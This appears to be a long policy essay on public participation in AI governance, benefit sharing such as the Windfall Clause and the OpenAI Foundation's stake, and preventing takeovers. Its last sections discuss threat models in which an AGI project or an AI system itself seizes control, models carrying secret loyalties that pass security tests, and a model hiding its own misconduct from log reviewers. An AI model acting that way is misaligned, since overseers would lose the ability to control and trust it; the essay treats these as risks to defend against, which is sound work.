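Consultations are useful for hearing from specialists and the people a rule would affect most, but they rarely reach anyone else. A binding vote is open to all eligible voters but is slow to arrange. In Switzerland, for example, campaigners have 18 months to collect the 100,000 signatures needed to force a national vote on changing the constitution.

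Companies can hold votes too. Facebook once promised to follow its users' decision on policy changes if 30% of them voted. In December 2012 about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed a set of changes that included abolishing such votes. Turnout was far below the threshold, so Facebook adopted the changes. Whoever sets the turnout threshold for a binding vote can therefore set it so high that the result is unlikely ever to bind them.

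### A citizens' assembly, step by step

The EPFL AI Center, part of a university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised a citizens' assembly on AI that met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it in enough detail to show where a sponsor can influence the result.

The first step is to choose the question. The Swiss organisers asked for proposals on AI in general, which left them little room to steer the assembly but produced general answers. In a survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals sets a limit on the most capable models. A narrow question produces a more usable answer, but it also lets the sponsor leave out options. For example, a developer could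 ask which safeguards a model needs before release without asking whether to release it at all. Members should therefore be able to amend the question.

The organisers then selected members by lot, first writing to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from this group, using a weighted lottery to meet quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. For example, if 60 of 100 volunteers have degrees but an assembly of 20 should have only eight graduates, each graduate gets a 13% chance of selection (8 ÷ 60) and everyone else gets 30% (12 ÷ 40).

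The weights corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. Graduates made up 44% of respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of members. But quotas can't correct for traits that nobody measures, such as a strong interest in AI, and a sponsor could leave out a quota that would bring in critics. An independent body should set the quotas and run the draw.

During the briefing, members hear from experts and question them. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction, and members also heard from two national politicians and the association CH++. By the end, members on average viewed AI more favourably, and one of their proposals asks for lasting research funding for institutions including EPFL. This doesn't prove the centre steered them, since the Swiss public already trusted universities far more than technology companies. Members also rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8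 out of 11, but people can't easily notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. A safer rule would let critics and supporters of AI each choose some of the speakers.

In the deliberation, small groups discussed what they had heard and narrowed eight clusters of issues to five. Facilitators can influence this stage by how much time they give each idea and how they summarise it, so the organisers brought in an outside association, Demoscan, to run it.

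Members then wrote their recommendations. Staff edited the wording on a large screen in front of the members, which made it hard to change the meaning unnoticed. The proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

The last step is to require a response to the proposals, and this was the Swiss assembly's weakest point. Its organisers call the proposals a "working basis" for political reflection and name no authority that has to answer them. A promise alone may not be enough. President Macron told 150 French citizens in 2019 that he would pass on their climate proposals unfiltered, then rejected three of them at once. In German-speaking Belgium, politicians who reject a recommendation from the permanent citizens' dialogue must explain why. An AI developer or ministry could accept the same duty, with a 90-day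 deadline and a public meeting where assembly members question the reply.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether the public could write one (Huang, Liao et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

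The researchers supplied 21 example statements and removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered unsuitable, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots at that time could not report anything. Today's agents can send an email, so removing it now would take a real policy choice away from the public.

Polis groups people who vote alike, and it found two groups. The researchers then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus:

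group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. One statement has the support of 98% of A and 60% of B, or 87% of everyone. Another has the support of 86% of each group. A majority vote would put the first slightly ahead, but it scores 0.59, against 0.74 for the second. The lowest score among statements in the public constitution was about 0.72, so only the second would have been included.

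The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found it about as helpful and harmless as the other model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. These tests didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular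 principle.

The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, the models it released in March 2024, but it could have ignored the results entirely. Anthropic calls its more recent constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. It says that publishing the document lets people give useful feedback, but it remains free to reject that feedback.

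### OpenAI's democratic inputs

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting AI's rules democratically (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the winning teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people. The grants produced prototypes and published code, and OpenAI formed a team called Collective Alignment to bring public input into its models.

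OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the larger test, which involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

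Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, but the participants never checked whether the proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI was also less willing to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

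OpenAI kept the final decision because participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political persuasion. That is a good reason not to adopt their preferences automatically. But OpenAI designed the study and could have given participants the time and information to weigh those effects.

Both companies asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to train or release a more dangerous model, which is the decision in case 1.

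### Dialogues and assemblies in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent effort is Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project. According to the project's *Democracy and AI*, six rounds in 2025 involved more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. The organisers use a stratified sample, recruiting set numbers of people from different parts of the population. They say institutions use the results to inform policy and deployment, but no government or developer has to act on them.

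The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 people, drawn by lot from all 27 EU countries, for three sessions over three months. The panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, and AI was one of many topics. *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work. That wording leaves the Commission free to disregard them.

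The UN dialogue in July drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The dialogue did not include an assembly of people chosen by lot. In September, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to add citizen deliberation to international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

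Organisers have already shown that a world assembly is practical, though on another subject. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how an algorithm picked points on a map, weighted by population, and local organisations looked for potential members near each one. The 105 people selected, who could advise governments but not bind them, were due to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026.

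### A world assembly with 1,000 seats

In case 3, people in countries without a vote bear the risk of a model that could disable their banks or hospitals. An assembly drawn from the whole world would give them a voice. With 8.3 billion people and 1,000 seats, each seat stands for 8.3 million people:

| | Population | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | 178 |
| United States | 350 million | 42 |
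| A country of five million | 5 million | 0.6 |

Americans would hold 4.2% of the seats, compared with 52% of the votes in Forethought's joint project, where votes depend on investment. The other 958 members would live in countries that have little or no control over the leading American developers. This distribution is much fairer to the people at risk, but it gives the American government a strong reason to ignore the result.

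In a 1,000-seat assembly, a country of five million people would have a proportional share of 0.6 seats, so a simple lottery would give it about a 45% chance of getting at least one. Nearly half of the UN's member states have fewer than 8.3 million people, the number each seat represents, so many would have no seat. Organisers could guarantee one seat to each of the 193 UN members and divide the other 807 by population. India would then have about 145 seats and the United States 35, but Tuvalu would have one seat for its roughly 10,000 people.

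The assembly may not need a member from every country, because its members are a sample of humanity rather than delegates of states. A nurse in one small country may fear an attack on hospitals for the same reasons as a nurse in another. A sample works less well when only one country faces a risk, for example because its banking system depends on a single foreign supplier, but the assembly could invite witnesses from countries without a member.

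India and China would together have about 348 seats, enough to block any decision that required a two-thirds majority. They could do so only if nearly all their members voted the same way, which is unlikely among strangers chosen by lot unless a government pressured them. A secret ballot would help protect members from authoritarian countries against such pressure. About a quarter of the world's people are offline, so some 250 members would need equipment, a connection or a place to meet.

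Meaningful discussion is also harder in a larger assembly. Global Assemblies, which runs assemblies of this kind, limits them to around 100 people for this reason. A thousand members would have to work in perhaps 50 groups of 20 and then combine their conclusions, which would give the staff who write the summaries more influence. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden that instead links a small group to a larger one. More than 1,200 residents gave their priorities for social care, 41 of them discussed the subject in depth, and the organisers then asked residents across the borough about the resulting ideas.

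The assembly would raise the legitimacy score in case 3 from 0 to 1 because outsiders could challenge the rules, though developers could still ignore them. Accountability would stay at 0 because members could not compel an explanation or award compensation. Countries could strengthen the assembly by requiring any developer that sells in their markets to meet the assembly's safety standards. A developer might comply to keep those markets, but it could still train and use the model at home.

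### Objections and replies

Many people know little about AI. In the Swiss survey, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with it. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the results clearer but left out part of the public that the constitution was supposed to represent. Four days of briefing won't enable someone to judge test results on network attacks, but it may be enough for them to decide whether a 5% chance of an attack on hospitals justifies a two-week halt, once specialists have explained the evidence.

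Assemblies are also far too slow for an emergency. The EU panel, for example, took three months. An assembly could help set thresholds in advance and later review how officials applied them. It would have to meet regularly, since the technology and public opinion change. In one of the projects OpenAI funded, 85% of participants on average supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy they had chosen.

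The best-supported criticism of public participation is that it is only for show, because the sponsor could ignore the result in every AI exercise described here. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warn that the UN dialogue could become a symbolic event whose substance governments ignore. They want named people in charge of each task, regular reports and a formal route for evidence from outside government.

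Assemblies can have real influence when a binding decision follows. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. A country could use the same sequence for a law on AI, though people in other countries would still have no vote.

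Finally, a majority may impose its views on a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this objection to Collective Constitutional AI, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this, because strong opposition in either group can keep a principle out. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If 5% of people object to one principle and otherwise vote with the majority, their objection barely affects the score. A randomly drawn assembly of 40 people would also have a 13% chance of including none of them.

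Requiring agreement from every group can leave contested questions to the developer, because only statements that everyone likes get through. Some divisive subjects can still win agreement across groups. One of OpenAI's grant teams produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. In every session, the same team found a few people who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. A majority vote would have overruled them. An assembly can record such dissent in its report, but if a rule threatens someone's basic rights, that person needs a court that can set it aside.

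## Sharing the gains

The levy the Swiss citizens' assembly proposed would give people some of the money from AI but no part in running it. An institution can also share access to AI systems or ownership of the companies that build them.

| | What the recipient gets | How the recipient could lose it | Does it carry a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash, or services that a fund pays for | The developer reports lower profits or breaks its promise | No |
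| Access | Use of models or computing power | The developer closes the account, or its government bans exports | No |
| Ownership | A share of profits and of any rise in value | The company issues more shares, or a government seizes them | Only if the shares carry votes |

Bostrom and colleagues argue that people have a claim to a share of the gains because they bear the risk. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that generative AI learns from material people have produced over centuries, so sharing the profits would acknowledge their work. Neither argument establishes how much a developer owes or to whom.

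### A promise made before the profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI developers sign a contract now to give away part of any extremely large profits they earn later. They suggest treating annual profits above about 1% of world output as a windfall. This threshold would rise automatically if AI made the world economy much larger.

Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion in a year and one company earns 2% of that, or $2 trillion before tax:

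| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,000 billion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| **Total** | **$2,000 billion** | **10.45% on average** | **$209 billion** |

The company keeps almost 90% of its profit before tax. The payment would come to about $25 for each person in the world, or $209 each if it went only to the poorest billion.

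The 1% bracket exists partly so that the company and the recipients can test the arrangement before the sums become enormous. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco's profits reached that bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the next one.

Today's AI developers would owe nothing under the clause. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is below $70 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. The clause therefore would not help someone who loses a job to AI now. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and want other policies for less extreme cases.

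A developer might sign because a promise to share unlikely profits costs little. "The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise cost about $650 million, not far above the $447 million that the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. By the same method, a 10% chance of owing the same amount from ten years ahead would cost about $170 billion. The best time to ask for a signature is before anyone expects the profits. That time may already have passed for the leading developers, none of which is known to have signed.

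### Making the promise hold

American courts generally favour enforcing promises to charity, especially if the recipient has relied on them, for example by setting up an organisation to distribute the money. Shareholders might object that such a large gift breaches the directors' duties. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should consider what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it. They also think that shareholders in Delaware would normally have to sue within three years of the signing. No court has tested these arguments on a clause like this one.

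The company's power is a harder problem. A business that earns 2% of world output could outspend any charity in court or bribe the officials meant to enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the company to pay the recipients' legal fees and to give them any AI that would help it win the case. They also suggest giving the recipients shares, which is probably the stronger protection if the transfer happens early, since it is easier to keep an asset than to collect a debt from one of the most powerful companies in the world.

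The company could also shift profits to subsidiaries that never signed the contract. If it split its $2 trillion equally among 20 of them, each would earn $100 billion and owe nothing. The contract should bind the parent company and count the whole group's worldwide profits, so that the company would owe $209 billion again. Selling the AI to a company outside the agreement wouldn't help much, because a fair sale price would count as profit. But the company could still avoid the payment by selling the AI to its founders at an unfairly low price, unless the contract also bound the buyer.

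Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) finds that tax havens capture a significant share of oil and mining companies' windfall profits during commodity booms. Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler (2025) conclude that special taxes on such profits need robust safeguards against avoidance. Basing an AI developer's payments on its worldwide profits would make havens less useful, but the developer could still keep its profits low by spending the money on larger training runs. Basing payments on the developer's market value would make this harder. The developer might then owe money in a year when it made a loss, but it could pay in shares.

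Governments could tax the windfall instead. A tax would have more democratic legitimacy than a private contract, and it would also apply to companies that refuse to sign one. But countries usually spend tax revenue on their own citizens, which is the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues give for a global clause.

### Who spends the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to distribute the payments:

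- **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund:** Experts from several countries would pay for the projects that improve lives most per dollar.
- **Windfall Trust:** Everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of a trust that could pay out cash or invest for later generations.
- **AI for Good Fund:** An oversight body would finance specialist teams that use AI to pursue agreed goals, such as better health.

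Cash lets people decide what they need, but some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good per dollar. The Windfall Trust would also have to identify and pay its beneficiaries, when hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document and bank fees could take much of a $25 payment.

The expert fund would be easier to run but would give a few managers control over vast sums. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring several managers to approve each grant, barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, and capping what any one country can receive. They would also have the fund's charter give an outsider the right to inspect its work and sue managers who neglect its purpose. Anthropic's trust has no such outsider, and adding one could work there too.

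### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and grants

The OpenAI Foundation already owns part of an AI developer, with a stake of about 26% in OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, then worth around $130 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. According to the Times, the value had almost certainly risen since. The 26% excludes those rights, and new share sales may have diluted it.

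The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. Almost all of it went to 208 community organisations across the United States, which received $40.5 million through the programme described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These organisations may well have made good use of the money, but they are all in one country, and the Foundation's mission covers all of humanity.

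The OpenAI Foundation's promises are much larger. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety and preparation for biological threats. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that this commitment had no time frame. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and OpenAI counts part of that towards the $25 billion. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

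That is up from the $7.6 million it gave in 2024, but at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to give the $25 billion it promised. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but if it were, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

Charities have criticised both the amount OpenAI has set aside for charity and who controls it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, campaigned in 2025 for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent body. The OpenAI Foundation's temporary advisory board, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, made non-binding recommendations for far more nonprofit resources and extensive consultation with communities. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, told WTOP News that people should also ask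 whether OpenAI's product serves humanity, which the size of its grants does not show.

The Foundation's spokesperson replied that the stake will support its mission to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity, TMTPost reports. In March the Foundation had said its work was "just beginning". It has some reason to go slowly, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and the Foundation had to hire people to choose the grants. But it controls OpenAI through separate shares, so it could sell part of its equity without losing the right to appoint directors. It could therefore publish a yearly minimum for grants that rises once the company is listed.

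In the example with $2 trillion in profits, a 26% stake would represent $520 billion of pre-tax profit, compared with $209 billion under the Windfall Clause. The clause would pay more only if profits passed about 13% of world output. But it requires the company to hand over the money each year, whereas the Foundation can hold its shares indefinitely.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told WFTV that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even if the founders keep their pledge, they will choose which causes to fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

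### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a country's people. Norway built one from its oil income, and it was worth more than $1 trillion by 2020. Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The constitution protected the savings but not the dividend, so a designer who wants people to receive money should protect both.

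O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version for AI called the Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies, pay everyone dividends and give each person a vote on how to use the shares, which nobody could sell. This would start sharing the gains immediately and give people some control. But buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and boards often have defences against any investor who acquires more than 10% or 15% of a company. Founders with special voting shares could also still outvote the fund.

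A small stake would not pay much either. A fund that held 5% of a $1 trillion developer and spent 3% of the stake's value each year would spend $1.5 billion annually, or about $4 per American. The American fund to which OpenAI would donate shares was still a proposal in the 2026 press reports.

### Access to models and computing power

Access can be worth more than a small payment. A hospital could use a model to read scans, and a government could use one to find weaknesses in its own networks before an attacker does. Poorer countries have so far obtained access mainly through their own spending or companies' commercial choices:

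- In March 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme that includes subsidised computing power for researchers and start-ups. It was renting out chips by 2025, but Indian taxpayers pay the subsidy.
- In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a year's free subscription to one of its cheaper plans. This reached many people quickly, but it was also marketing, and the company set the terms.
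- Some developers, including China's DeepSeek, publish model weights, which users in other countries can run on their own computers.

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills, but had no money of its own to provide. No organisation yet buys frontier AI for poorer countries on the scale that Gavi buys vaccines.

Money from a windfall could pay for computing time. If renting an advanced chip cost $2 an hour, 1% of the $209 billion payment would rent about 119,000 chips for a year, ten times the computing time planned for Europe's EFAI laboratory. Recipients would also need models that work in their languages.

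A country that relies on a foreign company's model can lose it overnight. When American officials had Anthropic restrict Fable 5, a foreign hospital that depended on the model would have had no say. Publishing a model's weights avoids this, but nobody can withdraw a published model if it proves dangerous. One compromise would be to run the models in regional data centres under contracts that guarantee several months' notice before access ends, except when an independent panel confirms an urgent danger.

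### Does sharing buy consent?

Generous sharing might make people accept a project they had no part in choosing. The argument needs four premises:

1. The benefits reach the people who bear the risk.
2. They are large enough to make up for that risk.
3. People can rely on receiving them.
4. People who gain overall have, in effect, agreed.

More modestly, O'Keefe and colleagues expect people whose living standards hold up to be less likely to support a drastic political response, and governments to be less likely to seize a company whose profits they share. That is plausible, but it concerns stability, and a population may be calm only because it has no means of objecting.

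The second premise is hard to meet. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. American agencies have often valued preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, a fair payment would be $1,000 a year, 40 times the $25 in the example. Under the Windfall Clause, the company also pays only if it succeeds, so an accident could happen before any payment is made.

The last premise fails even if the payment is generous. A person who refuses the money still faces the risk, so accepting it isn't evidence that they agreed to the risk. The arrangement resembles compulsory purchase, in which an owner receives a fair price for a house but can't refuse to sell.

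A case from the first nuclear programme illustrates the objection. Union Minière, a company in the Belgian Congo, earned huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare because it was worried about criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The money would have helped some Congolese people, but they had no say in the mining, the bomb or the offer.

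Defenders of sharing can reply that no developer will ever obtain everyone's consent, and that people with no say are better off with money than without it. They are right, and a poor country could use the money to hire experts and lawyers who would make its objections harder to ignore. But a charity or government that depends on a developer's grants also has a reason not to complain about that developer's models.

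A fixed formula would reduce that danger, because the developer couldn't cut off recipients who objected. Recipients could also elect some of the people who run the fund, perhaps through a world assembly drawn by lot. This would give them a say over the money, though still not over whether to release the model.

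## Preventing a takeover by leaders or by the AI systems themselves

A windfall fund can pay people only while whoever controls the most capable AI honors the contract behind it. Votes, vetoes and court orders also depend on that compliance. An institution founded for everyone's benefit could build an AI system so powerful that no one could force the institution's leaders, or the system itself, to comply.

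### How an AGI project could come to govern the world

In *AGI and World Government*, a note it describes as work in progress, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers can make an AGI reliably pursue the aims they give it.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over those aims, so it controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
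3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, while everyone else is far behind.
4. The project turns this lead into enough economic and military power to dominate the world before anyone stops it.

The project could still hand power back, for example by giving the model weights to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. If the first premise is false and the others hold, the AI system itself might end up in control.

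Even if each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have only about a 6% chance of being true. That chance still matters to someone drafting a charter, though it is too low to treat the conclusion as a forecast.

### How big a lead, and how fast it becomes power

Today's leads, which Amodei puts at a few months among American developers, are too small to satisfy the third premise. If task length keeps doubling every four months, a developer three months ahead has AI that can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's AI can. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the present rate, and the leader's AI could do tasks about 180 times as long.

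The premise therefore depends on acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving some abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is evidence of acceleration but far short of a tenfold increase. Forethought adds that the acceleration would have to last and that the project would have to manage without outside suppliers. It considers all this uncertain.

The fourth premise is harder to assess because some kinds of power need factories. A project with 10,000 military robots and factories that could double the number every six months would take five years to reach 10 million, which would give other countries plenty of warning. If the number doubled every month, it would take ten months. Cyberattacks and persuasion need no new factories, so a project might use them first to delay other countries' response.

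Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking, unless the project shared its model weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The weakest part of the argument is that Forethought mentions disarming other militaries without bloodshed but doesn't explain how a project would find every nuclear submarine.

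A joint project would face fewer rivals and could include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to stop. Preventing a takeover would then depend more on its members' vetoes over one another. Excluded countries might steal the weights, neglect safety or bomb data centres to avoid being dominated, so Forethought wants the project to offer them large benefits and credible promises early.

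Forethought concludes that the possibility of an AI project coming to govern the world counts in favour of a government-led project, because companies' rules were not designed to control political power and a chief executive might ignore the board. But it also thinks a company is the least likely of the candidates to gain that much power, since its government can monitor it and take it over. If, for example, a company had a 2% chance of dominating the world and would always rule badly, a national project with a 10% chance would be safer only if it would rule badly less than a fifth of the time. Forethought replies that the government would probably seize a successful company anyway, in haste and without its allies.

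### Why leaders would need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a handful of people seize a country, including an established democracy. They would not need a lead over the whole world to do this.

Soldiers who refuse orders can defeat a coup. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If it needs only 20 people because AI systems do the remaining work, that chance rises to about 82%.

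Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this check. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it passes its security tests but later serves that person. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any opponent could. This last danger exists in companies as well as governments, and it can start long before anyone attempts a coup.

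Replacing people with AI systems would also make it easier for those systems to take power themselves. If a leader had dismissed the human soldiers and the systems stopped obeying, the leader would have no troops to send against them.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Several parties should have the strongest systems.** Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their best models with a range of institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A legislature's investigators could then use a model as capable as the president's to look for signs of a plot. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's AI systems, a secret loyalty built into one company's systems would not extend to all of them.

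Giving several institutions copies of the model's weights makes theft more likely. If five institutions each had a 2% chance of losing their copy to thieves in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%. Letting institutions use the model on the developer's computers reduces that risk, but the developer could then cut them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread access is automatically safe. A sensible compromise is to guarantee access for a few public bodies that the developer can't cut off.

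**Developers should publish the rules their systems follow.** Outsiders can then see whose orders a system follows and what it will refuse to do, even for the chief executive. The rules should also cover models that staff use inside the company, because a coup would probably begin with those. Publishing the rules would reveal little that needs to stay secret. A military will want to withhold some instructions, but a committee of legislators with security clearance could read those.

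**AI systems should refuse unlawful orders.** *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) compares them to company officers, whose duty to obey the law overrides their duty to the company. An AI soldier built this way would refuse an unlawful order to arrest judges, which would restore part of the check that leaders faced when they depended on human soldiers.

Law is an imperfect guide to what AI systems should refuse, because a ruler who controls the legislature can make repression legal. Systems should therefore also refuse certain acts, such as helping to cancel an election or defy the highest court, even if a new statute permits them. Systems may also misread the law. If officials gave a million lawful orders a day and systems wrongly refused 0.1% of them, there would be 1,000 wrongful refusals a day, and officials would need judges who could rule on them within minutes. Governments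 may resist letting AI systems refuse orders at all, as the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

People have less control over an AI system that can refuse its leaders' orders. When it refuses, it should only decline to act, and it should never resist when authorised people switch it off or retrain it. Retraining should need approval from more than one institution, since someone plotting a takeover would otherwise train the refusals away.

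**Overseers should be able to read logs of the instructions given to AI systems.** If every important instruction is recorded where leaders can't alter it, a court or committee can find out who asked for what. But the record also gives spies a single place to look for a government's secrets. Splitting it among several agencies lowers that risk but slows investigations. Staff will need AI to search so many entries, and they should use a model from another developer, because the model that received the instructions might hide its own misconduct.

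**Someone has to check AI models for secret loyalties.** Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that in the most sophisticated kind, a model works towards a hidden master's goals in many situations without a trigger. They judged that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to. They list four defences: protecting the computers used for training, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They conclude that all four are significantly underdeveloped.

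Testing alone can't rule out that a model has a hidden loyalty. If the model revealed that loyalty in one situation out of 100,000, testers who tried 10,000 random situations would miss it about 90% of the time. This is a strong reason to also monitor the people who train the model, and to prevent any one person from changing its training alone.

These measures would slow down a legitimate government. During a cyberattack, waiting for two institutions to approve each response could be disastrous. The law could let AI systems carry out a fixed list of defensive acts immediately, such as disconnecting a power station from the internet, and require joint approval before anyone uses the systems against the country's own people. Plotters might disguise an attack as defence, but it would still appear in a log that others could read.

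### A guardian that isn't human

If people can't be trusted with such power, perhaps a well-meaning machine could hold it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system that would protect humanity from dangerous technology while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely.

The Nanny would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

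He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that monitoring them will become harder. He considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, and thinks the Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly while improving itself without limit. He dislikes bosses, but compares the Nanny to government, which people need because they harm each other without it.

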